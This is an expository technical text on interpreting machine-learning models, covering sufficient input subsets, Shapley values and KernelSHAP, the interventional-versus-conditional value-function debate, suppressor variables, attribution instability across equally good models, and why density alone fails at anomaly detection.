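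A feature is necessary for a decision if removing it alone changes the decision. A set of features is sufficient if removing everything outside the set leaves the decision unchanged. A feature can be necessary without being sufficient alone, or sufficient alone without being necessary. Let f(x) = max(x_1, x_2), which acts as OR when the features are 0 or 1, and let removing a feature mean setting it to 0. At the input (1, 1), removing either feature leaves the output at 1, so neither is necessary, but each is sufficient alone. For AND, which is min(x_1, x_2), both features are necessary at the same input and only the pair is sufficient.

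Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, search for small sufficient sets. They treat a decision as an output f(x) that reaches a threshold τ, and mask a feature by replacing it with its average in the data. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Start with all the available features. Try masking each one, then mask the one whose removal leaves the output highest. Repeat with the features that are left until none remain, and record the order.
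2. Start again from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one masked. Stop when the output reaches τ. The restored features form one sufficient input subset.
3. Mask that subset permanently and return to step 1 with the other features. Stop when they no longer reach τ together.

With a threshold of 0.7 and blanks as masks, step 1 first removes "glass" and "fragrant" from the beer review, because the score stays at 0.9 without them. It then removes "great" and "smell", which are tied, in that order. Step 2 restores "smell", which gives a score of 0, and then "great", which gives 0.9. The first subset is "great" and "smell". The remaining words still score 0.8, so the algorithm runs again and finds "fragrant". Only "glass" is left, and it scores 0, so the search ends. The algorithm thus identifies "fragrant", which occlusion missed, as a separate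 reason for the same decision.

Step 1 continues even after the output falls below τ because the output can recover as more features are removed. Carter and colleagues prove that removing any single feature from a subset makes it insufficient, though a smaller sufficient subset may still exist. Finding k subsets among p features takes on the order of p²k model evaluations. For one subset in a 784-pixel digit image, that is about 300,000. If the average input already reaches the threshold, the algorithm returns nothing, because the model makes that decision by default and no feature of this particular input explains it.

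Carter and colleagues compared the subsets with selections of the same size based on LIME and integrated gradients. The other selections often fell short of the threshold, which is unsurprising because only the subsets were chosen to be sufficient. A more informative test used 422 networks, each trained to predict whether a certain protein binds to a DNA sequence. The subsets matched the known binding patterns more closely than the alternatives did. The subsets also revealed a difference between two digit classifiers of similar accuracy. A convolutional network recognized a 4 from a few connected strokes, while a simpler network relied on pixels spread over the whole digit. A subset sufficient for one was typically insufficient for the other.

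### The Shapley formula

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's payoff among its members. For a model, the features are the members and the value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are known. With d features, feature i receives

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to the features in S. The first is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly those features come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds when the features arrive in random order.

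In the beer review, "glass" never adds anything, so only the order of the other three words matters, and there are six such orders. "Great" adds 0.9 in the one order where it comes after "smell" but before "fragrant", 0.1 in the two orders where it comes last, and nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1)/6 = 0.18, and "smell" has the same value. "Fragrant" adds 0.8 unless it comes last, so its value is 4 × 0.8/6 = 0.53. Before rounding, the three values sum to 0.9.

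*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) lists four properties that only Shapley values satisfy together. They are counterparts of the axioms for integrated gradients, but apply to v instead of f. Completeness becomes efficiency, which requires the values to sum to v(all features) − v(no features). The rule about unused features becomes the dummy property, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Symmetry and linearity keep their names. A single number per feature still loses information. Each feature gets 0.5 for both OR and AND at (1, 1), so Shapley values do not show whether one feature is enough or both are needed.

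### Cost, sampling and KernelSHAP

The formula uses v for every subset of features, and d features have 2^d subsets. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, and 30 have over a billion. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact calculation at about ten features. Finding v(S) can also require many evaluations of the model, because v(S) may be an average of the output over many replacements for the missing values. In their experiments with ten features, Aas and colleagues used up to 1,000 replacements per subset, so explaining one prediction could take about a million evaluations.

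The simplest approximation draws random orderings of the features and averages what each feature adds. The additions in any one ordering sum to v(all features) − v(no features), so the estimates satisfy efficiency even with a single ordering. Each feature's estimate becomes more accurate with more orderings.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a framework that Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. Its KernelSHAP algorithm fits a linear model to altered copies of the input, as LIME does, but weights each copy according to the number of features it keeps:

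k(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|)]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. For the four words of the review, copies with one or three words have weight 0.25 and copies with two have 0.125. The full and the empty review have infinite weight, so the fitted model must match their outputs exactly. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values: 0.18, 0.18, 0.53 and 0, where the fit with equal weights gave 0.25, 0.25, 0.6 and 0. When there are too many subsets to evaluate, KernelSHAP draws a sample of them, with probabilities that follow the weights, and fits the model to that sample.

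LIME and SHAP also make different comparisons. Aas and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a driver's probability of crashing. Shapley values show how much each feature contributes to the difference between this driver's predicted probability and the average for all drivers, while LIME compares the driver with similar drivers.

### A distribution for the missing values

We could replace a missing word in the review with a blank, but a patient's age has no equivalent blank value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes the value function as often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution and gives three common versions. Let x_S be the known values and X a random input from the data.

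- A single-reference value function takes the missing values from a fixed baseline x′: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest).
- An interventional value function draws them from the data without regard to the known values: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)].
- A conditional value function draws them from cases that agree with the known values: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Under the interventional and conditional versions, v(no features) is the model's average output, so the Shapley values sum to f(x) minus that average. These versions agree when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. To see the difference, let f(x) = x_1, let x_2 be an exact copy of x_1 in all the data, let both have mean zero, and let the input be (1, 1).

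| Known features | Interventional v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x_1 | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley values (x_1, x_2) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The value functions differ only when x_2 alone is known. Drawing x_1 independently then gives an average output of 0, while drawing it conditionally on x_2 gives 1, because x_2 = 1 implies x_1 = 1. With conditional draws, whichever feature is added first contributes the whole output, so each feature's Shapley value is half the output.

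### The dispute over the two value functions

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a version of the copied-feature example to argue for interventional values. They hold that x_2 should get zero because f does not depend on it. The dummy property does not guarantee this for conditional values, because it concerns v, and the conditional v changes when x_2 becomes known. They argue that the inputs of a program cause its output and that, in the theory of causation, you measure the effect of a cause by setting it and leaving everything else alone. Setting x_2 to 1 inside the program has no influence on x_1, so x_1 should keep its usual distribution.

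Aas and colleagues want v(S) to be close to the prediction when only the features in S are known. The conditional expectation is the guess that minimizes the expected squared error. In the example, anyone who sees x_2 = 1 can already work out the output, so under this view x_2 deserves credit.

The main objection to interventional values is that computing them requires running the model on impossible inputs. In the copied-feature example, the calculation combines x_2 = 1 with values of x_1 such as −1, although the two features are always equal in the data. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census record for a person whose marital status is "never married" and whose relationship is "husband". *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) imagines an image classifier that tends to label pictures with many random black pixels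 "dog". If black replaces the missing pixels, the explanation of a real dog photograph would partly reflect that tendency.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured how often this leads to wrong explanations. They generated data with 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In 1% of the cases, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five highest Shapley values. The interventional explanations were wrong for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest, while the conditional ones had a much lower error rate. Filling in features from other cases often mixed readings of 0 and 1, so the calculation created outliers. The correct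 explanation is unusually clear here because Frye and colleagues created the outliers in the data themselves. But the detector's task was to notice broken correlations, which is where interventional values should do worst.

Janzing and colleagues can reply that an input does not need to describe a possible person or object. They separate the numbers a program receives from the properties of the thing it is applied to, and the program has an output for (−1, 1) whether or not such a case exists. Frye and colleagues answer that a network's behaviour is uncontrolled where it had no training data, so averaging over such inputs is not a clean measurement of the program either. For example, three models of the copied features, x_1, x_2 and 11x_1 − 10x_2, give the same output on every real input, but their interventional Shapley values at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (11, −10). Each pair of values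 is correct for its formula, but the data do not favour any of the formulas over the others. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) uses the same fact in a proof, where changing a function away from the data changes its SHAP values without affecting any prediction on the data.

Conditional values are (1/2, 1/2) for all three models, so they face the opposite objection, that they credit features the model does not use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show this on health records from 25,535 people. Their linear model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit under conditional values and the other features received less. Conditional values therefore depend on which features the analyst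 includes in the explanation. Adding a third copy of x_1 to the example would reduce each share from 1/2 to 1/3.

Frye and colleagues reply that conditional values measure the information a feature carries about the output, not its role in the model's formula. This can help when a lender removes sex from a model but the remaining columns still reveal it. Interventional values for sex are then zero, while conditional values can expose the indirect dependence. Chen and colleagues agree that this is useful for finding hidden bias, but point out that a simple analysis of correlations can also find such columns.

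Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on whether an explanation should be true to the model or true to the data, and they test one case of each. In the first, they ranked loan applicants' features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of each applicant's features, one after another, with the average. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The second used 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and the conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. A linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes did about as well with interventional values. It took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six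 hours.

The loan result was to be expected, because interventional values describe exactly what happens when one input of a linear model is replaced and the others stay fixed. A real applicant who changed one feature would probably change others too. The accuracy figures from the two earlier papers have a similar weakness. Janzing and colleagues found smaller errors for interventional values in linear models, but they defined the truth as a feature's weight times its distance from the mean, which is the interventional value. Aas and colleagues reduced the mean error from 1.182 for KernelSHAP to 0.199 in an experiment with ten features, but they defined the truth as the conditional value. These results show that each method estimates its own target well, but they don't show which target to choose.

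The choice between interventional and conditional values can reverse an explanation. Aas and colleagues explained predictions of mortgage default from 28 features in 12 groups. For one customer, the same group of features lowered the predicted risk the most under KernelSHAP, which uses interventional values, and raised it the most under their conditional estimate. Recent papers also disagree about which version is standard. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes interventional values as dominant in recent work and in the most widely used software, and *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) also calls them the most common. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) says that the conditional version has become standard. Readers of a SHAP chart therefore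 need to find out which version it shows.

### Filling in features with generative models

Conditional values are hard to compute because each subset of known features requires its own conditional distribution. For a table with a few columns, one can estimate the distribution from similar cases in the data. For an image, no other picture is likely to match the known pixels, so the distribution has to come from a model.

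Frye and colleagues train a generative model that takes any subset S of the features and produces plausible values for the others. They run the classifier on these completed inputs and average the outputs to get v(S). They also propose training a second network to predict the classifier's output directly from a partly masked input. This is faster and more stable, but it doesn't produce completed inputs that one can inspect.

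They tested the generative version on a network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then retrained the network with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, yet its interventional value for sex, averaged over the data, dropped to zero. The two networks' explanations remained similar when computed with the generated replacements. Someone could therefore hide a model's bias from an audit based on interventional values while barely changing its decisions.

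A second test used measurements of abalone, a shellfish, to predict whether an animal was older than the median age. The four weights and three lengths in the data are closely correlated. Averaged over the data, Shapley values should show how much each feature contributes to accuracy, but the interventional version gave one feature a large negative value, as if it made the network less accurate. Generated replacements gave very different values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* applies networks pretrained for tabular data to the same estimation problem.

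When a generative model supplies the replacement values, its errors carry over into the attribution, and readers cannot tell from the attribution alone which model is at fault. More realistic replacements also may not help the people who read the explanations. In an audit with human analysts, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional Shapley values significantly raised the analysts' confidence without making their judgements more accurate.

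## Features the model uses and features that carry information

People take a high attribution to mean that the model uses the feature, that the feature is statistically related to the target (the quantity the model learns to predict), or that the feature causes the target. Some of these conclusions can be true when others are false. A fever helps a model predict an infection, but lowering the fever does not cure the infection. A model that receives the same temperature reading twice may ignore one copy, although both copies are equally related to the infection. A model can also depend heavily on a feature that has no statistical relation to the target.

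### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example from brain recordings. One channel picks up a signal of interest s, which shows which experimental condition a person is in, mixed with a disturbance d such as the heartbeat. Another channel picks up only the disturbance:

x_1 = s + d, x_2 = d

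The target s is independent of d. The model f = x_1 − x_2 recovers s perfectly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equal in magnitude, but x_2 alone carries no information about s. A feature like x_2 is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target, but it improves predictions by removing noise from a feature that is related to it.

For example, let s and d be Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviations 1 and 3. The best prediction from x_1 alone explains 10% of the variance of s, while both channels together explain all of it. If s = 1 and d = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the output is 1. Integrated gradients, with the data average as the baseline, and interventional Shapley values both give x_1 an attribution of 4 and x_2 an attribution of −3. Conditional Shapley values are 0.7 for x_1 and 0.3 for x_2, so the suppressor, x_2, also gets a nonzero attribution with this method.

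A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In another of the paper's examples, two classes differ only in the average of x_1, and the noise in x_1 is correlated with the noise in x_2. The best linear classifier gives x_2 twice the weight of x_1. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for x_1 alone and 0.04 for x_2.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high. Similarly, a model that identifies animals in photographs could need to account for lighting or for an object that partly covers the animal.

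### From weights to patterns

A classifier computes the target from the data, so its weights show how to extract the signal. They don't show which channels contain it. To find those channels, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues turn the model around and write each input feature as a multiple of the model's output ŝ, plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with ŝ:

x_i = a_i ŝ + remainder_i

Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ eliminates the remainder, which leaves

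a_i = Cov(x_i, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

The values a_i form the pattern. For a linear model with weights w, the covariances are the entries of Σ_x w, where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the heartbeat example, ŝ equals s, so Cov(s + d, s) = 1 and Cov(d, s) = 0. The suppressor gets zero, as in the two-class example.

Suppose we add a third channel, x_3 = s + e, where e is noise independent of everything else. The model x_1 − x_2 is already perfect, so it does not need x_3.

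| Feature | Weight | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| x_1 = s + d | 1 | 1 |
| x_2 = d | −1 | 0 |
| x_3 = s + e | 0 | 1 |

Weight and pattern therefore differ for both x_2 and x_3. The model uses x_2, which carries no information about the target by itself, and ignores x_3, which does carry some. Any model whose output is s has the same pattern, however it calculates s, so the pattern mostly describes the data. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* notes that the patterns of its classifiers match the difference between the two classes, measured one channel at a time.

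Neuroscientists often want to know which features carry information. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses patterns to find the brain areas that contribute to a speech decoder's decisions. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses them to relate connections between brain regions to behaviour. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues point to two recent extensions for nonlinear models, PatternGAM and PatternLocal.

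### Should an explanation mark a suppressor?

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues think not. Their argument has five steps:

1. People use attributions to check models and data, to discover scientific relationships, and to find features worth changing.
2. All these uses assume that a feature with a high attribution is statistically related to the target.
3. The most accurate model may depend on suppressors, which have no such relation.
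4. Common attribution methods give suppressors nonzero values.
5. These methods therefore cannot reliably serve the purposes in step 1.

They call the assumption in step 2 the statistical association property. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) likewise proposes defining an important feature as one statistically associated with the target. The heartbeat example proves step 3. For step 4, gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation reduce to the weights when the model is linear, and the same line of research extends the result to LIME, Shapley values and integrated gradients. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) confirmed it on synthetic data, where various methods assigned importance to the suppressors.

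Those who dispute step 2 can argue that an attribution describes the model, and that marking x_2 describes this model correctly. If the sensor for x_2 comes loose and records only zeros, the output becomes s + d and the mean squared error rises from 0 to 9, so an engineer needs to know that the model depends on x_2. Chen and colleagues would call an explanation that marks x_2 "true to the model", and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues accept that a developer may want a list of every feature a model uses, for example to delete the rest.

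But they question what it means to "use" a feature here. When the heart beats harder, both channels change by the same amount, so the output stays the same. The output depends on the number in the second channel but not on how hard the heart beats.

This ambiguity matters when an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or to correct another feature, such as a test score that differs between men and women for reasons unrelated to the job. Such a correction could make the output independent of sex. The attribution is nonzero in both cases, but the covariance between sex and the output is zero only if the correction works, so the auditor needs both numbers. The claim in Step 2 that an attribution alone cannot settle her question is correct, but that does not make the attribution wrong.

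The statistical association property also excludes too much. Let x_1 and x_2 each be 1 or −1 at random, independently, and let the target be their product. Each feature alone is independent of the target, but the two together determine it. A method with the property must give both features zero importance, so it can't explain a model that uses them to predict the target perfectly. Step 1 includes scientific discovery, and Haufe, Wilming and colleagues mention diseases that depend on a combination of genes. Such a method would miss those genes if they matter only in combination. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* replies that features related to the target only in combination with others can be of little practical interest and need a different interpretation. That is reasonable when the feature is a heartbeat, but not when it is one of the genes that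 a disease depends on.

Chen and colleagues suggest avoiding the conflict by rewriting the model in terms of independent underlying factors. Written in terms of s and d, the heartbeat model is f = s, so any method that gives unused features zero gives d zero. Outside made-up examples, though, researchers rarely know the factors. Nobody knows how common the problem is. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* calls the practical effect of suppressors hard to estimate and recommends simulations with realistic data from each field.

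Neither weights nor patterns show causation. Adding a voltage to the first channel would change the model's output without changing what the person is doing. Similarly, a loan applicant might make a change that improves her score from a bank's model but doesn't affect whether she repays the loan. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues cite a proof that recommending effective changes generally requires full knowledge of the causal relations between the variables, which observational data alone cannot provide.

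### Equally good models with opposite rankings

Even which features a model uses may depend on chance differences in training. Suppose that x_1 and x_2 both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.98, and that the target is x_1 + x_2 plus noise. The best linear model gives both features a weight of 1. Changing the weights to 1 + δ and 1 − δ changes each prediction by δ(x_1 − x_2). Since x_1 − x_2 has a variance of only 0.04, this adds just 0.04δ² to the mean squared error. With weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the added error is 0.01, while the predictable part of the target has a variance of 3.96. Weights of 0.5 and 1.5 add the same error but reverse the ranking of the two features.

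*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) defines a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's loss. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) say that a type of model has the Rashomon property if, for any two features in the same correlated group, one model gives the first a higher attribution than the second and another model does the reverse.

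From this property, they prove that no ranking of features can meet three conditions at once:

- Faithful: if a model gives feature j a higher attribution than feature k, the ranking puts j above k.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair. This has nothing to do with the completeness property of attributions, which concerns their sum.

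The proof considers two correlated features j and k, a model f that gives j the higher attribution, and a model f′ that gives k the higher one. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must keep the same order for both models. If that order puts j above k, the ranking is unfaithful to f′, and if it puts k above j, the ranking is unfaithful to f. No ranking of these features can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

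Caraker and colleagues checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical reasoning, but the logic was never in much doubt, because no single ranking can match two models that disagree. The result's importance depends on how often good models disagree.

Caraker and colleagues' theoretical argument applies to features that are interchangeable in the data. A training procedure that treats two such features alike should produce each ranking half of the time, provided exact ties don't occur (they acknowledge that their argument against ties is informal). Real features are seldom exactly interchangeable. They trained 50 models on breast cancer data with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 switched ranks in 48% of comparisons. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82, switched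 in only 2% because one feature was clearly more important. None of the three correlated pairs in a set of real loan data was unstable. Opposite rankings therefore require features that are both correlated and similarly important.

### What the survey measured

To find out how common this is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. For each pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value, they ranked the two by average absolute SHAP value in each model and counted the models whose ranking differed from the majority's. They called a dataset unstable if at least three of the 20 models (more than 10%) differed from the majority on at least one pair. By this measure, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable.

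The introduction to the preprint describes this as a change in the "most important feature", but the survey did not measure that. An unstable pair could be near the bottom of the ranking. The criterion also makes datasets with many features more likely to count as unstable, because they have more pairs that could cross the threshold. Of the datasets with fewer than 20 features, 35% counted as unstable, compared with 93% of the others.

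Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because 20 models will miss many borderline pairs. But 20 models can also flag pairs wrongly. According to the paper's appendix, a pair with a true disagreement rate of 5% crosses the threshold 7.5% of the time, so such errors could be common in a dataset with hundreds of correlated pairs.

*The Attribution Impossibility* is a preprint by three independent researchers and has not been peer reviewed. Some of its results conflict. With a correlation of 0.9 and a small difference between two features' true effects, one table gives a disagreement rate of 48%, while a finer test gives zero. Much of its quantitative theory concerns boosted trees and fits them only loosely. At a correlation of 0.9, the basic formula predicts that a model will split on the favoured feature 5.3 times as often as on the other, but the measured ratios were 1.3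 for trees with three levels and 1.9 for trees with six. None of these problems affects the short proof, which does not use the formula.

Caraker and colleagues tested neural networks separately from the survey, training 20 small ones on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 pairs of features, 87% were unstable, compared with 37% for XGBoost. Some of this instability could have come from sampling error in KernelSHAP, so they also explained a single network 20 times with different samples. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable in that test, and 4% with larger samples. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks, but this result comes from one dataset of 569 cases.

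Caraker and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and ranked words by the attention they received. The order changed for 14.5% of neighbouring pairs. They call this evidence preliminary. With only five models, one model that orders a pair differently is enough to cross the 10% threshold, and attention weights are not attributions as the proof defines them.

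### Averages and ranges over good models

Their remedy, DASH, trains many models, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and averages the results. As the number of models grows, the averages for two interchangeable features approach the same value. The ranking can then include a tie, which gives up completeness but keeps stability. In practice the averages are never exactly equal, so Caraker and colleagues divide the average difference between two features by its standard error and treat the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96.

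In simulations with correlated features, averaging 25 models reduced the disagreement rate from 16–19% to below 4%. On the most unstable pair in the breast cancer data, the rate fell from 45% to 30% with 25 models and to zero with 50. The zero is probably an artifact, because only 50 models existed and every sample of 50 would contain the same ones. This pair needs about 120 models according to the preprint's own formula.

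An earlier paper, *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), reported ranges instead of averages. It measures a model's reliance on a feature by how much the error grows when random values replace the feature. The range from the lowest to the highest reliance among all good models is called model class reliance. In the example with a correlation of 0.98, a tolerance of 0.04 allows any weights from (0, 2) to (2, 0). The reliance on each feature, measured as the increase in mean squared error, is 2 in the best model but ranges from 0 to about 8 across the good models. Because the range starts at 0 for each feature, a good model can do without either one.

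The two ranges do not show that a good model must use at least one of the two features. *Variable Importance Clouds* keeps this information by recording how much each good model relies on every feature. In the example, the models that ignore x_1 are the ones that rely most on x_2.

Finding these ranges is hard for most types of model because it requires searching a whole set of models. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good tree of a certain kind, so it can calculate the range directly, or estimate it from a sample if there are too many trees. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) also considers all the models in the set, but reports that existing importance measures for Rashomon sets are unstable.

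Another option is to give a group of correlated features a single score instead of ranking them against each other, as *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI* (2025) does. In the example, a group score for x_1 and x_2 would avoid choosing between them when the data barely support a choice.

### One deployed model or the data

If a bank refuses someone a loan, the explanation must be about the model that made the decision. That model's weights are fixed, so retraining cannot change what it did. An explanation averaged over 25 other models might include reasons that had little to do with the refusal. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged, and Caraker and colleagues recommend that anyone debugging such a model report its own SHAP values with a warning about instability.

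The warning matters to the applicant too. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, Caraker and colleagues compared explanations from 25 models for 6,602 refused applicants. For 43% of the applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on the model. Each explanation could be correct for its own model, but an applicant told to seek a higher bonus might have been told to seek a higher salary if the bank had used a different random seed.

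They also claim that an audit for discrimination based on SHAP values is a coin flip when a stand-in for a protected attribute is correlated with another, similarly important feature. This is true if the audit is meant to cover every model the bank might have trained. An auditor who examines only the deployed model will get the same feature ranking each time, apart from sampling error. She can still misjudge whether the model treats people unfairly, for example by mistaking a suppressor for a predictor, but such errors don't come from differences between retrained models.

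A researcher who wants to know which genes are related to a disease is asking about the data, and she has no special reason to rely on any single model. She can use patterns to see which genes vary with the predicted outcome, and ranges over good models to see which genes aren't needed for prediction. If two genes are nearly interchangeable in her data, she may have to report them as tied until she can collect samples in which they differ.

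## What it means for a configuration to be probable

The probability of one exact configuration, the density at a point and the typicality of a sample are different quantities, and a feature that raises one can lower another. A high log p(x) for a photograph therefore does not by itself show that such photographs are common, that the model often generates them, or that this one contains nothing unusual.

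### The most probable sequence is not a usual one

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.9, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003. Each sequence with exactly ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences. Exactly ten tails therefore come up in about 13% of runs, and between 5 and 15 tails in about 94%. Seeing 100 heads in a row would be good reason to suspect that the coin's probability of heads is higher than 0.9.

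The typical set makes this idea precise. Let H be the entropy, which is the average of −log p(x) over the distribution. A series of N independent draws x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ belongs to the typical set if

|H + (1/N) Σ_n log p(x⁽ⁿ⁾)| ≤ ε

for a chosen tolerance ε. The average log-probability of the draws must therefore be within ε of the distribution's average. For the coin, H is 0.325 nats per flip (a nat is the unit of log-probability with natural logarithms, and one nat corresponds to a factor of 2.72). A sequence with ten tails has exactly this average, and each additional or missing tail shifts it by 0.022. With ε = 0.11, the typical set consists of the sequences with 5 to 15 tails. The sequence of 100 heads averages only 0.105 nats per flip, so it falls outside the set because it is too probable.

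For continuous features, volume replaces the number of sequences. If 1,000 independent features each have a standard Gaussian distribution, the log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. A typical sample has a squared distance of about 1,000, so the log-density at the centre is about 500 nats higher, a factor of 10²¹⁷. Yet nearly all samples lie between 29.5 and 33.7 from the centre, with a typical distance of 31.6. At half that distance the density is 10¹⁶³ times higher, but a thin shell there has about 10³⁰¹ times less volume. If the features were pixels, the centre would be a plain grey image and the samples would look like television static. Sampling would practically never produce the grey image, even though it has the highest density.

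*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) describes two ways to find anomalies with a density model. Density scoring flags x if log p(x) is below a threshold. The typicality test, which Nalisnick and colleagues proposed because of the geometry just described, flags x if log p(x) is too far from its average in either direction. In the Gaussian example, the log-density of samples has a standard deviation of 22 nats. The plain grey image's log-density is 500 nats above the average, so the typicality test would flag it but density scoring would not.

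### Density depends on the coordinates

Density is probability per unit of volume, so stretching an axis lowers it. For example, if Y is the natural logarithm of an income X and has a standard Gaussian distribution, then X has a standard log-normal distribution. The density of X peaks at 0.37, while the density of Y peaks at 0, which corresponds to X = 1.

| X | Y = log X | Density of X | Density of Y |
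|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | −1 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The two scales describe the same incomes but rank them differently. The probability of an interval, however, is the same on both scales. For example, the probability that an income falls between 0.9 and 1.1 is 0.08 on either one.

The general rule is the change-of-variables formula. If f is an invertible function and z = f(x), then

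p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J_f(x)|

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f, and the absolute value of its determinant measures how much f stretches volume near x. The derivative of the logarithm at 0.37 is 2.72, and 0.66/2.72 = 0.24, as in the table.

The effect grows with the number of features. Image files typically store a pixel as roughly the 1/2.2 power of the light intensity. If a grey photograph has 4,096 pixels and a darker copy has every stored value halved, converting both to light intensities raises the copy's log-density by about 3,400 nats relative to the original's, without changing either picture.

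The difference log p(x) − log p(x′) therefore also depends on the coordinates, unless f stretches volume by the same factor at both points. Rescaling all pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 does this, so it leaves every difference unchanged. After a nonlinear conversion, a different feature may appear to account for most of a configuration's log-density.

### Why a perfect density model may miss anomalies

Le Lan and Dinh use the change-of-variables formula to argue that density cannot identify anomalies by itself. Their argument runs as follows:

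1. With unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model, a continuous invertible change of representation should not affect which objects a detector flags. The new representation contains the same information, and what we want to judge is the object. Classification works this way: a rule that separates points inside a sphere from points outside it gives the same labels in Cartesian coordinates as in a radius and angles.
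2. Density does change with the representation, by the formula above.
3. A change of representation can remove all differences in density. If the density is positive throughout a convex region, replace x_1 by its cumulative probability, x_2 by its cumulative probability given x_1, and so on. The new features are uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 everywhere. Density scoring cannot distinguish any two points, and the typicality test accepts all of them.
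4. Another change can produce almost any ranking. For any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive number, there is a representation in which the density at each point equals s(x). It keeps every feature except the last, which it stretches by a factor of p(x)/s(x).
5. Neither density scoring nor the typicality test therefore meets the requirement in step 1, even with the exact density. To find anomalies, one needs a further assumption about the representation or about the anomalies.

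An example with one feature illustrates step 4. Suppose x is uniform between 0 and 1. If we stretch the lower half to twice its length and squeeze the upper half to half its length, the density becomes 0.5 in the lower half and 2 in the upper half. A density threshold of 1 then flags every x below 0.5. If we instead stretched the upper half and squeezed the lower half, the same threshold would flag every x above 0.5.

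Fixing the distribution of the representation, as a normalizing flow does when it maps images to a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem if there are two or more features. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any two points, a map can exchange their densities without changing the overall distribution. The map first makes the distribution uniform, then swaps the points by rotating a small region around their midpoint, and then reverses the first step. A flow could therefore fit the data exactly and still place a given photograph either near the centre of the Gaussian or far from it.

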